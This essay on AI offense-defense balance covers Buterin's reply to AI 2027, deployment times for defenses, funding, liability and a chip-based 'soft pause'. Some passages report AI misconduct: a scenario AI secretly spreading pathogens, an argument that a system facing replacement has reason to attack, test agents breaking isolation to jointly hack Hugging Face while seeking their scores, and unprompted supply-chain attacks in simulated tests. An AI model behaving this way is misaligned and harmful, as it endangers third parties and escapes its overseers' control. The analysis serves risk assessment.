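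Their objection is serious, but the summary of their case doesn't measure the imbalance in biology. It compares weapons with defenses in general, but the better comparison is with the defenses people could have if they prepared. A halt would also be very hard to achieve, as they acknowledge.

### Buterin's reply

Buterin responded to this kind of worry in a July 2025 essay, *My response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which developers build superhuman AI by 2027, leading by 2030 to either something close to utopia or the death of everyone. Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's essay to comment on it, in *Vitalik’s Response to AI 2027* (2025).

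In the version of the scenario where everyone dies, an AI secretly spreads engineered pathogens and then kills nearly all of humanity within hours. Buterin mainly objects to the assumption that the leading AI becomes almost unimaginably powerful while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. In the same scenario, AI has cured cancer and aging by about that time. He argues that a world that could do this could also clean its air, detect infections immediately and strengthen people's immune systems.

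He suggests that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate detection threefold, and stronger immune defenses 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these reduce transmission 18-fold, just enough to stop cases of a virus like measles from growing if each infected person would otherwise infect 18 others. But a year earlier, he had suggested to 80,000 Hours that cleaner air would reduce transmission roughly twofold. With that figure, the total reduction is only ninefold, and each infected person would still infect two others.

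Buterin makes a similar case for cybersecurity. He expects defenders to win in the long run because they can use the same AI to find flaws in their own systems. He would protect people from an extremely persuasive AI by giving them their own AI assistants, which would warn them when something is trying to manipulate them.

Buterin is right that the scenario, which predicts very powerful attacks, should also have considered very powerful defenses. But his reply holds only if ordinary people and governments have AI that is nearly as good as the attacker's and that the attacker doesn't control. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the worst case, in which one developer's AI makes a sudden leap, for instance by finding a way to get 100 times as much computing power, and then uses it to find every other improvement before anyone else can. Defenders would then have no time to catch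 up. People would also have to install the defenses before they are needed, which is a separate problem from inventing them.

A gradual path would give defenders a better chance. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* suggests that the first AI systems to attack might be no stronger than humanity. A system that expects its developer to replace it in a few months has a reason to act as soon as it has even a small chance of winning. Failed attacks by weak systems would do some damage, but people would learn from them what to prepare for.

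An incident in July 2026 shows how such an attempt might begin. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

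The intrusion shows that AI agents can coordinate an attack on a real company without a person telling them to. It is also some evidence that ordinary defense works, because Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. But the agents weren't trying to take over anything or cause as much damage as possible, so the case is little evidence of whether defenders could stop a system that was trying to do either. It also doesn't show whether AI helps attackers more than defenders overall, since we can't tell from one successful break-in how many others failed.

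In September, AISI reported how often models in simulated tests attacked targets outside their assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software the targets relied on. GPT-6 Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so the figures don't show how often the public version would do this.

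## Can defenses be installed before dangerous capabilities spread?

Many defenses take longer to install than open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. In hacking, open-weight models are now roughly four to seven months behind. A software company can repair a flaw in that time, but a national network for detecting new pathogens takes years to build. Defenders who wait for a dangerous capability to appear will usually finish too late. They could start some of the most useful work much earlier, but few organizations have a good reason to pay for it.

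### How long each defense takes

The table compares several defenses with an adaptation buffer of seven months, the upper estimate for hacking. The times come from past cases and published plans, except in the respirator row, which uses an invented production rate of one million a month.

| Defense | Time needed | Finished in seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing one difficult flaw (PHP) | 83 days | Yes, but websites still have to install the repair |
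| Clearing the backlog of open-source flaws Anthropic has reported | Nearly 4 years at the recent pace | No |
| Translating one well-tested program into Rust (Bun) | 11 days, plus later fixes | Yes |
| Translating 100 million lines of open-source code (the Great Refactor) | About 5 years | No |
| Making US federal grantees buy DNA from companies that screen orders | 11 months from announcement to full effect | No |
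| Monitoring sites that partly cover 45 percent of Americans | 5 years, mostly for known diseases | No |
| Reusable respirators for 40 million essential workers | 40 months | No |
| COVID vaccination of half of American adults | About 15 months from the virus's genome | No |
| The same, with a vaccine ready in 100 days | About 7 months | Barely |

Vaccine development times are counted from when somebody finds the virus, not from when an AI model appears. In the buffer before dangerous capabilities spread, scientists can only prepare. Once an outbreak starts, they have to develop the vaccine while the virus is spreading.

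Attackers need time too. A hacker might use a new model on the day he downloads it, but someone planning a biological attack still has to get materials and equipment and learn laboratory skills. Defenders against biological attacks therefore probably have longer than seven months. Nobody knows how much longer, and better AI advice on laboratory work would shorten that time.

### Why copying is faster than installing

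A model's weights are a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit a second can download in a little over two hours. The copy works exactly as well as the original, and anyone without powerful enough hardware to run it can rent some.

Each hospital that wants to protect itself has to get a budget approved, sign a contract, test the new software on its own equipment and find a time when it can safely turn machines off, even if other hospitals have already done the same.

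Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predict that AI will change the labor market slowly because organizations take a long time to adopt new tools. They acknowledge that attackers don't face this delay. Defenders usually do, so the slow adoption that reassures Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs is a reason to worry about security.

Starting early makes a large difference. If 5,000 organizations begin a security upgrade when a dangerous capability appears, and half of those remaining finish every six months, about 2,200 are still exposed seven months later. Starting a year earlier would reduce that number to about 560.

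Whether developers can start early on a defense depends on how much they need to know about the threat. They have to identify a flaw before they can repair it, or a pathogen before they can design a PCR test for it. But offline backups, respirators, untargeted sequencing and memory-safe languages also work against threats nobody has identified. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, plans to favor biological defenses that work against any pathogen.

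Installing general defenses is the best use of the time before a threat is known, because it leaves less to do afterwards. The drawback is that an organization may pay for years of protection against an attack that never comes.

### Why defenses are underbuilt

Much of the benefit of a defense goes to people who didn't pay for it. Suppose air filters would cost a factory owner $100,000, save him $40,000 in sick leave, and prevent $150,000 worth of illness among his workers' families and other contacts. Society would gain $90,000 overall, but the owner would lose $60,000, so he doesn't buy them. Clean air in a shared building is partly a public good, so markets supply too little of it.

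Software has the same problem. A volunteer who repairs a free software library may protect millions of people and earn nothing for it. Security can also be less valuable to one organization when others neglect theirs. If an intruder can get into a hospital's network through a careless supplier, the hospital gets less protection from the money it spends on its own security.

When a defense works, people may conclude that they never needed it. Before January 1, 2000, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars repairing programs that stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Little went wrong, and many people decided the danger had been a hoax. That campaign also had advantages that AI defense lacks, because everybody knew the deadline and a company that missed it would mainly damage its own business.

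Voters don't seem to reward preparation much. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that Americans rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Politicians therefore have more electoral incentive to fund relief, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

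### Can governments do the work?

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this weakness in their own strategy. Resilience needs Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to send warnings and practical advice to thousands of local organizations. They think decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have left the US government bad at such work. The government has taken little concrete action even on measures that both optimists and pessimists about AI support, such as independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

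They think this explains much of the appeal of denial. A president can use emergency powers to restrict a few AI companies, which puts the burden on the companies that created the risk. They would rather improve ordinary government, but warn that otherwise politicians may have to adopt restrictions that cost more and work less well.

Their diagnosis is convincing, but it weakens their case for relying on resilience. If the government can't coordinate hospitals and water companies now, it may not learn to within a seven-month buffer. Denial would also need capable officials, but they would deal with far fewer organizations.

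The United States has recently reduced its capacity for cyber defense. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and essential services, lost roughly 1,000 people in 2025, about a third of its staff. That September, the federal government also stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which sends warnings to state and local governments. A year later, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a pilot program with the center. The pilot may replace some of the lost help, but OpenAI can end it whenever its priorities change.

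### The August 2026 letter

On August 27, 2026, more than 100 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a "global surge in cyber defense" in OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread within months.

The signatories want every organization to treat security as an urgent incident and put it ahead of everything except its most critical operations. If repairing a system would interrupt an essential service, they want the organization to protect the system another way and check that the protection works. They want governments to pay for defense, starting with services that lack staff or money, and AI companies to provide access to models, "significant funding", training and practical help.

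The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* points out that the letter doesn't specify any sums of money. It also sets no deadlines, so nobody can say whether a government or an AI company has done its share. Many of the signatories sell the AI models and security products they recommend. This doesn't make the warning wrong, but a hospital might reasonably wonder whether to buy another product or hire another technician.

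The most useful part may be the advice to security companies to measure progress by how many organizations they have protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether repairs work. Most available figures are instead for flaws found or dollars promised.

### What has been funded

Private funders have pledged large sums but paid out much less. The OpenAI Foundation, the biggest new funder, held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 but gave only about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It has since sped up, approving $1 billion in grants and paying out several hundred million in the eight months to December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The New York Times.

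Only part of that money is for resilience, since the Foundation also funds medical research, community programs and work on jobs. By about June 2026 it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants under its AI resilience program, which covers biological and computer defenses but also AI model safety and AI's effects on young people. Grants for the last two are worthwhile but won't pay for equipment such as filters in schools.

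| Source | Promised, planned or requested | Provided by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, all programs | $25 billion for medical research and AI resilience, with no deadline; $1 billion approved for all programs | Several hundred million dollars |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million in grants nearing completion in mid-2026 | Not given |
| OpenAI, help for essential services | $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support | Not given |
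| UK Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Not given |
| CDC genomic surveillance | $70 million requested for 2027 | About $155 million in 2026 funding |

WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the Foundation's $25 billion commitment has no time frame. At $1 billion a year, the money would take 25 years to spend. That pace might suit medical research, but it is far too slow for installing defenses within a seven-month buffer.

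OpenAI's separate six-month, $1 billion pledge is mainly in-kind help, starting with American operators, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Frontline Cyber Defense After Models Surface Zero-Day Flaws* (2026). The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so if they received the whole amount, each would get about $20,000 worth of access and support. A large utility could use that well, but a small one may have no employee with time to act on the results.

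Public money is harder to find. The US state and local cybersecurity grant program, which Congress created in 2021 with $1 billion over four years, offered about $375 million in 2023 but only about $92 million in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the company agreed with the federal government in September 2026 to give American governments free licenses and half-price use of its models. Agencies still have to pay people to repair their systems.

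Britain's AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The project has more than £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Such research might make AI less dangerous, but it wouldn't protect a hospital from someone who misuses a model.

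Some of the most promising defenses are cheap compared with these pledges. Respirators for 40 million workers, the Great Refactor and a year of IFP's proposed airport and patient sequencing would together cost less than $1.4 billion. A government or a large foundation could pay for all three, so lack of money isn't the main reason they remain unbuilt. Somebody has to decide to buy them, hire people and keep going after public attention fades.

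### Subsidies, advance purchases and mandates

A subsidy can fix the factory owner's problem. If the government paid slightly more than $60,000 toward the filters, he would gain money by installing them, and his workers' families would still benefit. Subsidies suit poor organizations best, which may want protection but be unable to afford it. The subsidies need to cover labor as well as products, because free software doesn't help a clinic that has nobody to install it.

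Advance purchase commitments help when nobody makes enough of a product. A government promises to buy a certain amount at a set price if the product meets a standard. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of their COVID vaccine if it received authorization. This guaranteed the companies a customer if the vaccine succeeded, without making taxpayers pay for one that failed.

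The same method could work for respirators. Say a new factory would cost $50 million, and its owner expects a one in five chance of an outbreak that would bring in $150 million in profit. The expected profit is $30 million, less than the factory would cost, so she doesn't build it. If government orders guaranteed another $25 million in profit, she would. The government would also have to store or distribute the respirators so that people could use them in an outbreak.

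Governments can mandate defenses instead of persuading each organization to adopt them. A building code can require clean air, and a law can require device makers to keep supplying security fixes. But mandates take time. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital parts, came into force in December 2024 but gave manufacturers three years before most of its rules applied. An unfunded mandate can also force a small hospital to choose between buying a firewall and paying a nurse.

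Subsidies make most sense for hospitals and open-source maintainers, advance purchases for respirators and lamps, and mandates for companies that can pass the cost on to customers. All three depend on officials choosing sensible standards and enforcing them, a capacity that Kapoor and Narayanan think is missing.

### Buterin's liability proposal

In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests making people legally responsible for damage, so that they choose their own precautions and less central planning is needed. He distrusts detailed AI rules because they go out of date. For example, SB-1047, a proposed California law, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but developers soon found much cheaper ways to train good models.

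He considers making the users of AI liable, along with the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. Liability for users appeals to him because they decide what the AI does. This liability would encourage companies to sell tools that follow instructions closely, instead of systems that pursue goals on their own. But some users are anonymous or too poor to pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would also hold companies responsible.

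His more unusual idea is to hold the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over while causing a catastrophe. If an AI broke into a company's laboratory robots and used them to make a pathogen, the company might have to pay for the harm. Owners of dangerous equipment would then have a reason to secure it, even against risks that no regulator had thought of.

A company facing a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage would have an expected liability of $1 million a year, and should be willing to spend up to that amount each year to eliminate the danger. But if the company is worth only $20 million, it can't lose more than that, and its expected loss falls to $20,000 a year. Compulsory insurance could restore some of the incentive to reduce the danger, because an insurer might refuse to cover a laboratory with poor security.

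Liability works badly in the worst cases. No company could pay for a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people, and Buterin accepts that lawsuits wouldn't restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI. Liability could also be unfair. If hackers broke into an old scanner that a hospital couldn't update, the hospital would have to pay for the harm the hackers did. A law could reduce that unfairness by excusing owners who took reasonable precautions, or by making the device's manufacturer share the cost.

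### The short-timelines critique

Buterin writes that the most compelling criticism of his original essay came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that d/acc would be a good plan if strong AI were 50 years away, but that AGI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, the world couldn't build all its defenses in time, so it would also have to slow down dangerous AI, even if this upset powerful people.

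The times in the table support them. Several defenses need around four or five years even without opposition or a budget crisis, and those projects would protect only part of society. Buterin admits that his first essay had no specific plan for slowing dangerous AI. In 2025 he proposed starting with liability and adding a "soft pause" on AI hardware if he became convinced that stronger action was necessary.

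The aim of the pause would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. One version would work like this:

1. Manufacturers build a secure chip into new industrial AI hardware, but leave consumer devices alone.
2. Every week, the hardware needs digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
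3. If it receives all three signatures, it runs for another week. If any is missing, it stops.
4. The same signatures work for every device, so the three bodies can't keep one country's machines running while they shut down another's.

Ordinary developers would hardly notice the system until somebody used it. Buterin would exempt laptops and accept some evasion by small countries, because stopping the last few percent would require much more intrusive controls. He also thinks a rule that treats everyone equally is safer than export controls, which assume that one's own side can be trusted with the technology.

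Any one of the three bodies could stop the world's AI hardware by withholding its signature. If each had an independent 5 percent chance a year of doing so for a bad reason, the chance that at least one did would be about 14 percent a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make an unjustified shutdown less likely, but it would also make the hardware harder to stop in a real emergency.

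The chips needed for a soft pause also have to be installed before it can be used. If the world's AI computing power tripled each year and every new machine had the chip, 11 percent of the total would still lack it after two years. Switching off all the machines with the chip would therefore cut computing power by 89 percent, just short of Buterin's lower target. Reaching 99 percent would take about four years, so governments would need to order the chips well before a frightening result appears.

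Better training methods would gradually offset the cut in computing power. If the computing needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, developers with a tenth of their former computing power could match their earlier results after about 15 months, and those with a hundredth after about 31 months. They would probably take longer in practice, because research on better methods also uses a lot of computing power.

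### Does d/acc need denial?

On short timelines, defensive acceleration does need denial, and Buterin more or less concedes this. His soft pause is a form of denial because it controls chips to keep people from obtaining dangerous capabilities. It would need some of the same tools that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, including special hardware and inspections. It also depends on a single chokepoint, which is one of Kapoor and Narayanan's main objections to denial.

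The concession is limited, because Buterin would stop everyone's industrial hardware only for a short period after warning signs appeared, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep some capabilities from certain groups all the time. Buterin calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps", since he expects that anything a supercomputer can do will probably run on a laptop five years later. He relies on defenses for lasting safety and wants the pause only to give people time to build them.

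A pause in AI development would give defenders more time against some threats than against others. It could delay a more powerful model, but it couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded. It is therefore better suited to preventing superintelligence than to stopping a criminal who already has a capable open-weight model.

Defenders would also lose most of their AI computing power for finding flaws, translating old code or designing vaccines, although factories could still make respirators and technicians could still install repairs. Exempting defenders would help them, but somebody would have to decide who counted as a defender, and Buterin designed the system to prevent exemptions.

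If a pause delayed the next dangerous capability by two years, defenders would have 31 months instead of seven. By then, the DNA screening rule would be in full effect, and a factory making a million respirators a month would have supplied 31 million of the 40 million workers. The Great Refactor would be about half done.

These gains assume that people use the time. Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The COVID vaccines give him some support, since scientists developed and tested them in under a year, while most vaccines in earlier decades took much longer. But the US government mostly failed to restock its respirators in the decade before COVID.
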